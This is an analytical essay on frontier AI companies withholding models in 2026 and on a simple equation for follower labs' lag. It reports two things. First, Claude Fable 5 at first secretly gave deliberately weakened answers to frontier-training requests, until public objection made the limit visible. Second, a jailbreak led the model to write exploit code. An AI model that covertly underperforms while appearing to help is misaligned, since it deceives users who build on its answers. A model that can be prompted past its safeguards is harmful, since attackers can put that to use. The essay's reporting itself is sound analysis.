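A separate restriction covered help with building frontier models, such as work on "pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure, or ML accelerator design" (system card, quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*). At first, Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to such requests without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed this in one paragraph of the 319-page system card, and that Anthropic estimated it would affect roughly 0.03 percent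 of traffic.

Researchers objected within hours. Lambert called it appalling to lose access to the best models in this underhand way. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, said Anthropic would keep using its top model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Anthropic had defended the limit as a way to avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms. The day after the release, it apologised and made the limit visible. From then on, Fable 5 would openly pass requests for help with frontier training to Opus 4.8, as Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* explains.

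The hidden version would have hurt followers more, because an engineer who isn't told that an answer was weakened may build on it and lose days finding out why a training run is slow. An engineer who sees a notice can try another company's model. But even the visible version lets a company sell a model to everyone while denying competitors one of the uses that matters most to them.

The filter probably misses a lot. The system card's examples concern large-scale training and chip design, but much of a follower's daily work is ordinary programming. The distillation prompts Anthropic has described look like requests any customer might send, so a filter that checks requests one at a time would let many of them through.

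### What companies withheld in 2026

| Model | Restriction | Dates | Length | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal, then partners only | 24 February to 9 June, when Fable 5 came out | 105 days | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | No access for any customer | 12 June to 1 July | 19 days | US government, though Anthropic widened the cut-off |
| GPT-5.6 | Partners only | 26 June to 9 July | 13 days | OpenAI, at the government's request |
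| OpenAI's mathematics model | Results published, model internal | Announced 6 October | Unknown | OpenAI |
| New Anthropic frontier models | No general release | Announced 30 November | Continuing | Anthropic |

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because it considered the model too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release. How long it did so depends on what counts as a release. Anthropic released Fable 5, which it described as similar in capability, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview, so customers could then buy general ability at that level. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from around the end of June, treats Mythos as still withheld after four months, and by that stricter standard Anthropic is still withholding it now. In September the company opened Fable 5.1 to everyone but kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models,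 cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports. It did the same with the 5.2 versions in November.

Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using it or Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

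The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every model the company tested could write the same code, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If so, the suspension didn't keep this ability from Chinese developers. Anthropic had judged Mythos 5 too risky for public release, and the Center for AI Safety argued that Fable 5 might be too risky as well if people could easily get round its safeguards. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

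Moonshot allegedly distilled Fable 5 to build Kimi K3, but Fable 5 had been available for only 18 days, three in June and 15 in July, before Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. That is very little time to collect answers, filter them and train on them, which supports Lambert's view that Fable 5 came too late to affect K3.

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 models widely, but the government asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) agrees to this as a short-term step but objects to making it the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, developers and companies. The public got access on 9 July, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 models are here* (2026).

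An executive order of 2 June asks developers to give the government their new models 30 days before general release, which may make some delay routine. But companies that comply may lose little time if they use the month for testing they would have done anyway.

In October OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by what its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* calls an "internal frontier model". The company had not released the model, as *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) confirms. The model worked on roughly 4,000 problems, and most results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Competitors therefore learned that the results were possible and roughly how much computing they took, but couldn't query the model. They could train on the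 manuscripts, though 722 is far fewer than the million or so prompts that Lambert considers usual for distillation.

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it was putting off pretraining its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The training delay gives followers more time to catch up, but the release pause takes away the next model they would have learned from.

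Anthropic is keeping its current models on sale (Rojas, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, 2026). The newest, Claude Fable 5.2, came out on 9 November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards added. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra, which followed GPT-5.6. So in early December, anyone who can get an account, even dishonestly, can still query models at or near the best that either company has announced for general use.

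### Why companies withhold

Companies usually say they withhold a model to prevent misuse. This reason is most convincing when the model can do something harmful that no released model can, and it weakens as competitors catch up. OpenAI reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while using about a third as many output tokens. Once GPT-5.6 was on general sale, withholding Mythos Preview could do less to keep that level of hacking ability from attackers, although attackers still had to get past OpenAI's safeguards.

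Companies also have a legal reason to wait, because many requirements apply at release. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report, including assessments of catastrophic risk, before they publicly deploy a frontier model. New York's RAISE Act will add the same requirements at the start of 2027, and the EU AI Act requires evaluations and risk assessments for the largest models on the European market. *Beware delaying public deployment* lists all three as rules that delay or could delay public release. A company can postpone some of these duties by keeping a model internal. The Fable 5 order added a less predictable risk, which is that a company can spend months preparing a release and then have to withdraw it within three days.

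In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive proposes legislation that would reduce this difference. The legislation would require risk assessments for internal training runs as well, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

Companies also withhold models to protect them from distillation and theft. Anthropic cited the need for time to protect its weights better as one reason for delaying its next training run.

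Companies have the strongest commercial motive to hold back a model that speeds up AI research. Selling it would speed up competitors' research too, and would take up chips that the company could use for its own experiments. A former frontier-company researcher told Field and colleagues that $100,000 of compute might be worth $1 million in AI researchers' salaries. At that ratio, a company short of chips would do far better to use the model internally. But it would still need customers or investors to provide the $100,000, because saving on salaries doesn't bring in money.

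### Whether a company could afford to release nothing

A startup founder in the same study thought people overestimated the chance of secrecy, because labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and have to show investors that revenue is growing. Anthropic has raised money on that scale, taking in $65 billion in late May at a valuation of $965 billion, Quartz (2026) reports.

At the founder's 2025 figure of $20 billion a year, $65 billion would last a little over three years. That figure is what a lab has to raise on top of its revenue. A company that stopped selling would lose that revenue too, and its costs have probably risen since 2025, so the money would run out much sooner unless investors kept funding a model that earned nothing.

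Shareholders might accept the withholding of models for a while. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading that month, rose roughly 7 percent after the company announced its November measures, so shareholders evidently don't object to all restraint. But this is weak evidence that they would accept a complete halt, because the current models stayed on sale. Nolan also reports rumours that weekend of an encryption breakthrough at Anthropic, which might have moved the price too.

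Competitors make holding back more expensive. Customers who wanted something close to Mythos Preview could soon buy OpenAI's GPT-5.5 instead, and their money pays for a competitor's chips. If all the leading companies withheld their best models at once, none would lose customers to another's better model, but each would have more to gain by being the first to sell.

Customers also bring knowledge that AI companies lack. A researcher at a frontier company told Field and colleagues that AI companies have vast incentives to trade with the rest of the world because they have so little expertise outside AI. A drug company, for example, may find a use for a model that the model's developer would not have thought of, and pay well for it.

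Recruitment could make companies either more or less willing to hold back. Field and colleagues' interviewees mention a culture of boasting about capabilities, which encourages companies to show what they have. Amodei, however, says that many people joined Anthropic because of particular responsible practices, and that other companies took more interest in those practices when candidates cited them as the reason for turning down an offer. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

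A leading company can probably afford to hold back its newest model for several months while it sells the previous ones. Those sales will shrink as competitors release better models, so it can't do this indefinitely. Releasing nothing for a year or more looks much harder. A lab inside a large technology company, such as Google DeepMind, could hold out longest because the parent's other businesses can pay for its chips. An independent company would need funding from investors, or perhaps a government, who believed that its internal model would soon be worth far more than the lost sales.

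### What AI researchers expected

In August and September 2025, before any of the 2026 episodes, Field and colleagues asked researchers whether companies would publicly deploy models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public deployment and six gave mixed answers, for example that it would vary by company. Of all 25 interviewees, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research ability for internal use.

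The sample is small and far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed to take part. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, and five came from non-profits and the rest of the industry. The team found researchers through papers on self-improving AI, relevant conference workshops and personal recommendations, so people who give the subject little thought are probably underrepresented. The team also used Claude to sort the answers into categories. The answers are a useful guide to how informed people reason about withholding, but they can't show what AI researchers in general expect.

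The interviewees' most common argument for internal use was competitive advantage, which came up in 12 interviews. Limited compute came up in ten and the risk of capabilities spreading in six. Ten interviewees also mentioned financial pressure to release models, but fewer than half that number expected public deployment. Three doubted that companies could keep their advantage, given leaks, spying and parallel discovery.

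Seven thought the government might step in to stop companies from keeping such models to themselves, and one of them predicted that the FBI would raid the companies. In June 2026 the American government instead intervened to restrict public access.

Both main predictions have been partly right so far. On 4 June Anthropic published an essay saying that AI was doing a growing share of the company's research tasks and significantly speeding up its progress. Five days later it released Fable 5, its most capable public model at the time. This matched the minority's prediction that companies would sell research-capable models. But Anthropic tried to stop customers from using the model for frontier AI development, which is much of what the majority expected companies to keep for themselves.

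### Repeated delay or lasting withholding

So far, leading companies have mostly held models back only temporarily. In each of the three cases that ended in 2026, customers got the model, or one of similar general ability, within four months of the restriction starting. OpenAI held GPT-4 back for six months, longer than in any of these cases, so there is no clear trend towards longer delays. The government caused one of the three restrictions and requested another, and both lasted less than three weeks.

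More than nine months after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, the public still can't use a Mythos model without the cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Holding it back doesn't seem to have stopped followers from catching up in hacking. Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 in AISI's network tests, even though Mythos 5 had never been on general sale.

These cases probably understate how much companies withhold, because they include only models that the companies chose to announce. Outsiders learned about OpenAI's mathematics model when OpenAI published its results. If the company had kept the results to itself, the model would not appear in any count.

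Anthropic's November pause could turn into something more lasting. Amodei has proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. If Anthropic finishes a stronger model during the release pause, its researchers could start using it to develop the next model after two weeks, while customers and followers would have to wait until the pause ended.

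## Using unreleased models to automate AI research

During a release pause like Anthropic's, the company's researchers can still use the newest model to help build its successor, which should then be better at that work. Followers also use AI in their research, but usually weaker AI. Whether the leader's use of an unreleased model lengthens the lag depends on how much it speeds up the leader's research and how soon followers have a model that can do the same for them.

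### How a model helps to build its successor

So far, AI models have helped AI researchers mostly with programming. A researcher describes a change to the training software, and the model writes it, tests it and fixes whatever breaks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes how the company is handing a growing share of AI development to its models. According to Scientific American, Claude was by then writing more than 80 percent of the code that went into Anthropic's systems, up from a few percent before Claude Code came out in early 2025.

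The model can also run experiments. It writes several versions of a training method, tries each on a small model, compares the results and decides what to try next. Anthropic gives each new Claude model a small version of this job. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model, and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. *The Research Loop* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, while Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The improvement is large, but it is on a task where the model can tell whether a change helped just by timing the code.

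An unreleased model can write the hard tasks that reinforcement learning needs, along with the software environment and checker for each. It can then attempt the tasks and keep the ones it solves only some of the time, since those are the useful ones for training. It can also write example solutions for its successor to learn from, filter out the bad ones, and grade answers that no program can check.

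The company trains the successor with all this, then replaces the old model with it. If the new model is better at research, the next round goes faster. The end point, where an AI system designs and builds its successor with no human help, is usually called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic says it hasn't reached that point yet. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic distinguished AI that "collaborates" with researchers from AI that "leads" by making decisions such as which direction the research should take.

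People still have good reason to make those decisions themselves. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing an evaluation is much like designing a training task, because both need a problem that a model can solve only with the intended skill. So a model might write thousands of training tasks, but few good ones. The companies' unreleased models may be better at this than the public ones METR tested.

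### The leader's own teacher

A leader that withholds its best model can still distil it, using its full reasoning text and output probabilities, which outsiders don't get. While the model is withheld, a follower's best teacher model is its own newest model, another lab's open-weight model or an older model that the leaders still sell.

Distillation mostly brings a student up towards its teacher's level, so the leader also needs reinforcement learning to get a model better than its internal one. But the leader's new model starts reinforcement learning at roughly the internal model's level, while a follower's model starts at the level of a weaker teacher. Suppose the internal model solves a certain kind of physics problem once in ten attempts, and the best open-weight model solves it once in 2,000. To collect 1,000 correct solutions, the leader needs about 10,000 attempts and the follower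 needs about two million, which a follower with few chips might not attempt.

The advantage is probably smaller for ordinary skills. If Lambert is right that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher, an older model will be good enough to generate much of the training data.

The leader can also distil its best model into a smaller one to run more copies on the same chips. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford's rough guess that AI companies use their own AI with about 10,000 times the compute that ordinary users have. Even a follower with an identical model would need enough chips to use it on that scale.

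### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on how much this speeds up a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside the company for 11 weeks between August and October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and went through internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the data analysis. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

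The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of doing METR's analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says this may be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled, but it wouldn't be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

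METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused most of it, perhaps 80 percent. If Anthropic is now moving at 1.9 times its earlier pace, AI supplied about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the pace would be about 1.2 times the earlier one. With the lower estimate of 1.4, AI's contribution is about 0.3. Both are large effects for a technology that contributed little to AI research two years earlier, but a company would pull away from its followers much more slowly with a gain of 0.3 than with a gain of 0.7.

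METR also reports that AI working alone can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". So the acceleration METR measured came from people working with AI.

### Other explanations for the acceleration

Large-scale reinforcement learning may have sped up progress first at OpenAI and later at Anthropic. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running blog thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and that Anthropic's models didn't speed up by a similar amount until late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

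METR partly agrees, since it thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. The disagreement is about why the fast pace has lasted, and Anthropic removed METR's reasons for crediting AI from the public version. The next year of results should help settle this, because a single change of method would leave Anthropic improving at a steady, higher rate, while a working loop in which AI speeds up AI research would raise the rate again.

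dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data and prefers a mixture of the two. On this reading there was a jump when Anthropic moved to the larger Mythos models, followed by progress about 1.63 times as fast as before. METR's data count against a jump alone, and Mowshowitz explains that this depends on the unreleased models. Anyone who looked only at public models could reasonably say that Mythos was a one-off step and that the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same.

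Followers can train a larger model too if they have the chips, and they have known how to train reasoning models since DeepSeek published R1. But if Anthropic's advantage comes from using its best model in research, a follower needs a comparable model before it can have the same advantage.

### What Anthropic removed

METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details could speed up its competitors. METR saw several key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, but could not publish them.

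A competitor that knew Anthropic's bottlenecks, or how much a new method had improved Anthropic's training, would have a better idea of which experiments to run. News of o1 helped DeepSeek in the same way, by showing that an approach could scale.

The redactions are good evidence that Anthropic thinks followers lack this knowledge and would gain from it. They are weaker evidence that followers would gain much, because Anthropic can't be sure what its competitors have worked out, and a company loses little by redacting too much.

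Anthropic sold Claude Fable to the public throughout METR's visit and still thought it had secrets worth protecting, so it presumably doesn't believe that followers can recover them by querying the public model. Pausing releases therefore adds little protection for such secrets. It does deprive followers of the use of the model as a teacher and as a research assistant.

Secrecy also leaves outsiders unsure how fast the leader is moving. In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the overall speedup had passed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's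 Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* says that evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. METR's assessment is unusual mainly in how much Anthropic let outsiders see.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

An AI system that makes researchers three times as productive does not make progress three times as fast. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, works through the difference in two steps. The starting point is Anthropic's claim that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors were each merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so Kwa uses a standard formula from economics:

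researcher speedup = (increase in code)^(share of time once spent on coding)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, the speedup is the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Kwa lowers this to 2.5, partly because AI tends to write longer programs for the same purpose and partly because some of the extra code is barely useful.

Research also needs compute. Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimate Kwa uses, suggests that

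overall research speedup = (researcher speedup)^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45

If compute stays the same, researchers who work 2.8 times as fast make about 1.8 times as much progress. To double progress, they would have to work 3.5 times as fast.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates a much higher requirement. Models improve through better algorithms and larger training runs, and faster researchers directly improve only the algorithms. If each normally supplied half of progress, algorithmic progress would have to triple for the total to double. Cotra allows for an increase of two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments in roughly equal measure, so labour has to increase by the square of that factor, to between four and nine times its usual level. Researchers need still more help to keep up the new pace, because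 easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. Cotra guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast, though the true figure could be well above or below that.

Anthropic's staff have informally put the figure at about 12, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. Their reports are a weak check, though, because people are bad at judging this about themselves.

Kwa recalls an earlier METR trial in which programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster, although it had slowed them down by about 20 percent. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises the questions of exactly what staff were asked in an earlier survey and how long they spent answering.

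Under these formulas, the leader's advantage over followers is smaller in research progress than in labour. If AI made the leader's researchers ten times as fast and a follower's only three times as fast, then with Greenblatt's exponent and no change in compute, the leader's research would speed up 3.5 times and the follower's 1.8 times. The leader's advantage would be more than three to one in labour but less than two to one in progress.

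### What could slow the loop

The most obvious limit is the supply of chips for experiments. An AI system may produce a thousand ideas in a day, but testing them still requires experiments on real models. Suppose a project takes four weeks of work and four weeks of waiting for experiments. If AI reduces the work to almost nothing, the project still takes four weeks, so research goes at most twice as fast.

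Researchers might get around this by choosing their experiments better or running smaller ones. Tom's Hardware describes a dispute over how far that can go. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought thinks a shortage of compute might not slow a rapid improvement in software until its late stages. Epoch AI replies that if thinking can't substitute for experiments, progress from software alone will stall for lack of chips.

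Long training runs are harder to avoid. A new pretraining method is no use until someone trains a full-size model with it, which takes weeks or months. If a new model needs six months of research and three months of training, making the research ten times as fast cuts the total from nine months to 3.6. That is 2.5 times as fast, and even instant research would make it only three times as fast. Companies can avoid some of the wait by giving an existing model more post-training, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

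Whether the loop keeps accelerating depends on how quickly returns diminish. If each new model makes research twice as fast but the next model takes one and a half times as much work, each generation takes three quarters as long as the one before. If the next model takes three times as much work, each generation takes one and a half times as long, even though the AI keeps getting better at research.

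Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's research from accelerating further over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz points out, so outsiders can't check how thoroughly METR examined each of these limits or what it found.

### Chips and algorithms

A shortage of chips limits Chinese labs more than American ones. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about seven percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. These are single sites, so the gap between the two countries' total capacity may be smaller. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

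The gap could widen. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced American developers together probably had less than half. These developers can therefore grow faster than the world's supply of chips for a while, by taking over compute that others now use. Kwa says compute is tripling every year. By Greenblatt's formula, that makes research about 1.6 times as fast each year without any help from AI. A follower whose compute grows more slowly will lose ground even if its AI is just as good.

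Yet most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years has come from algorithmic progress rather than larger training runs, according to Kaplan (2026) in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. About 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform 10^26 operations in roughly three months, and by 2026 that is no longer an exceptional number of chips.

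Using unreleased models to automate AI research makes secrets more valuable. A follower that learns of a better algorithm can use it straight away on the chips it has, whereas learning how the leaders did an enormous training run wouldn't give it the chips to do the same. The more of the leaders' lead comes from algorithms, the more of it they can protect by keeping secrets, and the more of it they can lose to a thief or a departing researcher.

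Chips still matter for discovering the algorithms. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A Chinese lab may therefore have enough compute to train a frontier model but too little to run the experiments needed to learn how. Such a lab depends heavily on spillovers, so it has the most to lose if leading labs publish less and release no models.

### Followers automate too

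Followers can run the same loop with a weaker model. As long as the leaders keep selling good models, followers can use those for part of the work. If the leaders stopped selling them, followers would still have their own models and each other's open-weight ones.

How long followers would have to wait depends on when a model becomes good enough to make a real difference to AI research. Kwa reports that code output per person at Anthropic rose quickly, from 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, when staff began using Mythos Preview, and eight times in the second. A follower that gets a comparable model eight months after Anthropic might see a similar rise with the same delay.

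Moonshot may be about there. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro, which other Chinese labs can download, came close to Mythos Preview in general ability in October. But it was much weaker on Surge AI's test of senior engineering judgement, and research probably depends more on such judgement than most benchmarks do. Moonshot also needs chips to run the model, and a chip running an automated researcher can't run an experiment at the same time. A lab with a tenth of the leader's chips will have fewer automated researchers and run fewer experiments.

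One advantage of going second is that followers know automation is worthwhile, because METR's headline figures remained public after the redactions. A lab that doubted whether to use scarce chips to automate its research now has a good reason to try.

### When a head start compounds

Automation can widen the gap in capability without lengthening the lag. Suppose the leader's first generation of models takes 12 months and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before. A follower starts nine months later and keeps to the same schedule, so it always stays nine months behind. When the leader finishes its second generation, the follower is finishing its first. When the leader finishes its fifth, about 16 months later, the follower hasn't quite finished its third, so the nine-month lag now amounts to two generations of progress instead of one.

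The lag grows only if the follower is slower as well as later. If it starts at the same time as the leader but takes twice as long over every generation, it finishes the first generation 12 months after the leader, the second 21 months after and the third almost 28 months after. A shortage of chips or the loss of a good teacher model could slow the follower in this way. The leader could add to the follower's disadvantage by spending the extra revenue from its better models on more chips.

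Diminishing returns help the follower. If each generation of models takes longer than the last, a nine-month lead gives the leader a smaller and smaller advantage in capability, and a follower that keeps going will be close behind even if the lag in months never changes.

Chinese labs are behind and have fewer chips, so their lag seems likely to grow somewhat if the leaders' research keeps accelerating. As of July, Kimi K3 was still on the existing Chinese trend, so Moonshot had neither slowed down nor visibly sped up. That trend should steepen if Moonshot's own models speed up its research in 2027 as much as Claude sped up Anthropic's in 2026, but better models will help much less if Moonshot is limited by chips.

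## What happens to the lag when releases stop

Chip supply, secrecy, competitors' releases and automated research all affect the lag at once, so their combined effect is hard to judge without some arithmetic. The equation below can show which of these factors matter most and which combinations would leave followers behind for good. Its numbers are invented, so it can't predict how far behind Chinese labs will be in 2028.

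### A simple equation for the lag

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower closes a fixed fraction of its distance to the leader each month, whatever the knowledge comes from. To see what releases contribute, that spillover has to be split in two. Suppose the leader gains g points a year on some index of capability, while the follower gains

h + s_r × (distance to the best public model) + s_o × (distance to the leader)

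Here h is the follower's yearly gain from its own research. s_r covers channels that require a released model, such as distilling it or using it as a research assistant. s_o covers all other channels, including papers, news that a method works, employees who change jobs and stolen code. If s_o is 1, a follower six points behind gains from these other channels at a rate of six points a year.

Call the follower's distance to the leader D and the internal–public gap R. The best public model is R points below the leader's best, so the follower's distance to the public model is D − R. The distance to the leader grows by whatever the leader gains, less whatever the follower gains:

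change in D per year = g − h − s_r × (D − R) − s_o × D

When D is small, spillovers are small and the leader pulls away. When D is large, spillovers are large and the follower closes in. D therefore settles at the value where the change is zero:

D = (g − h + s_r × R) / (s_r + s_o)

This holds only while D is at least R. The equation assumes that a follower learns nothing from a public model it has already overtaken, so beyond that point the s_r term disappears. It also disappears when leaders release nothing, which leaves

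D = (g − h) / s_o

The leader gains g points a year, so a gap of D points is a lag of 12 × D / g months. Once D stops changing, the follower improves at the same pace as the leader, so the backward-looking and forward-looking lags are equal.

### Five worked cases

Let g be 18, roughly Anthropic's yearly gain on the ECI excluding Mythos Preview. Let h be 8, and s_r and s_o both be 1.

| Case | Calculation | Distance | Lag |
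|---|---|---|---|
| Full release (R = 0) | (18 − 8) / 2 | 5 points | 3.3 months |
| Best public model 4 points behind (R = 4) | (18 − 8 + 4) / 2 | 7 points | 4.7 months |
| No release | (18 − 8) / 1 | 10 points | 6.7 months |
| No release, leader twice as fast | (36 − 8) / 1 | 28 points | 9.3 months |
| No release, both twice as fast | (36 − 16) / 1 | 20 points | 6.7 months |

Stopping releases doubles the lag, because with these numbers releases supply half of the spillover. The follower falls further behind until the larger gap brings in enough extra spillover through the other channels to replace what releases supplied. After that, it keeps pace at the longer lag.

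A partial restriction adds less to the lag than a full one when the best public model is close behind the best restricted one. At 18 points a year, a gap of four points delays the public's access to each model by about 2.7 months but adds only 1.3 months to the lag. A gap larger than ten points would add nothing more, since the follower would already have overtaken the best public model. R also depends on the best model that anyone sells. GPT-5.5 Pro was less than two points below Mythos Preview on the ECI, so once it was on sale, Anthropic's restriction would add only about two weeks to followers' lag, according to the equation.

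The lag also takes time to grow. If leaders stopped releasing models tomorrow, followers could still learn from the last public ones. A follower starting five points behind would need almost four months to overtake those models. Its distance from the leaders would be about eight points after a year and nine after two. A pause of a few months in releases would therefore end long before it had its full effect.

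In the last two cases the leader doubles its pace, perhaps by using its unreleased models in research. If the follower's own research doesn't speed up, the lag grows to 9.3 months. If it does, the lag goes back to 6.7. Without releases, the lag in years is

(1 − h / g) / s_o

so what counts is the follower's own pace as a share of the leader's. (METR's central estimate for Anthropic, a pace 1.9 times the earlier one, is close to the doubling here.)

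It is uncertain whether Chinese labs would speed up as much. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* reports that more and more Chinese scientists see self-improving AI as a promising route to general intelligence. But they tend to expect progress from AI that interacts with the physical world, rather than from a fast loop of self-improvement in software. If they focus on AI that interacts with the physical world, h might rise late, or rise in skills that language-model benchmarks don't measure.

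### Months of lag and points of distance

The third and fifth cases have the same lag, 6.7 months, but the distance is 10 points in one and 20 in the other. If both developers doubled their pace again, the distance would grow to 40 points and the lag would still be 6.7 months.

On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2 where the follower scores 50 percent, the ECI formula implies that a leader ten ECI points ahead would score 88 percent and one 20 points ahead would score 98 percent. The follower's model fails half the time in both cases, while the leader's fails about one time in eight with the ten-point lead and almost never with the 20-point lead.

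If both rates doubled every year instead of only once, the distance would grow without limit and eventually double every year too. The lag would settle at about four and a half months, shorter than 6.7 months because the rates would rise again before the distance could settle.

Automation could even shorten the lag. The last two cases leave s_o at 1, but better AI might also help a follower read papers and rebuild other people's methods faster. If g, h and s_o all doubled, the distance would stay at ten points and the lag would halve to 3.3 months. Automation helps the leader keep its lead only if it speeds up discovery more than imitation, and there is much less evidence about its effect on imitation than on discovery.

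### The Nelson–Phelps model

Economists have used equations like this one since the 1960s to study how new technology spreads. *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (Nelson and Phelps, 1966) starts with the example of American farmers. Better-educated farmers took up new techniques sooner because they could understand the technical journals and tell good ideas from bad ones. Less-educated farmers sensibly waited until a neighbour had succeeded with them.

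In the first of two models, the technology in use is the best that was available a fixed number of years earlier, and education shortens that delay. If the frontier moves faster, the delay stays the same and the gap in technology widens.

Nelson and Phelps thought it unreasonable that the delay in their first model did not depend on how profitable the unused techniques were. In their second model, users each year close a fixed fraction φ of the gap between the technology they use and the best technology. If the frontier advances at rate λ, the gap settles at λ / φ of the level in use. For example, when the frontier advances three percent a year and users close ten percent of the gap, the best technology ends up 30 percent better than what people use. Doubling the frontier's growth to six percent doubles the gap to 60 percent, but shortens the time lag from 8.7 years to 7.8.

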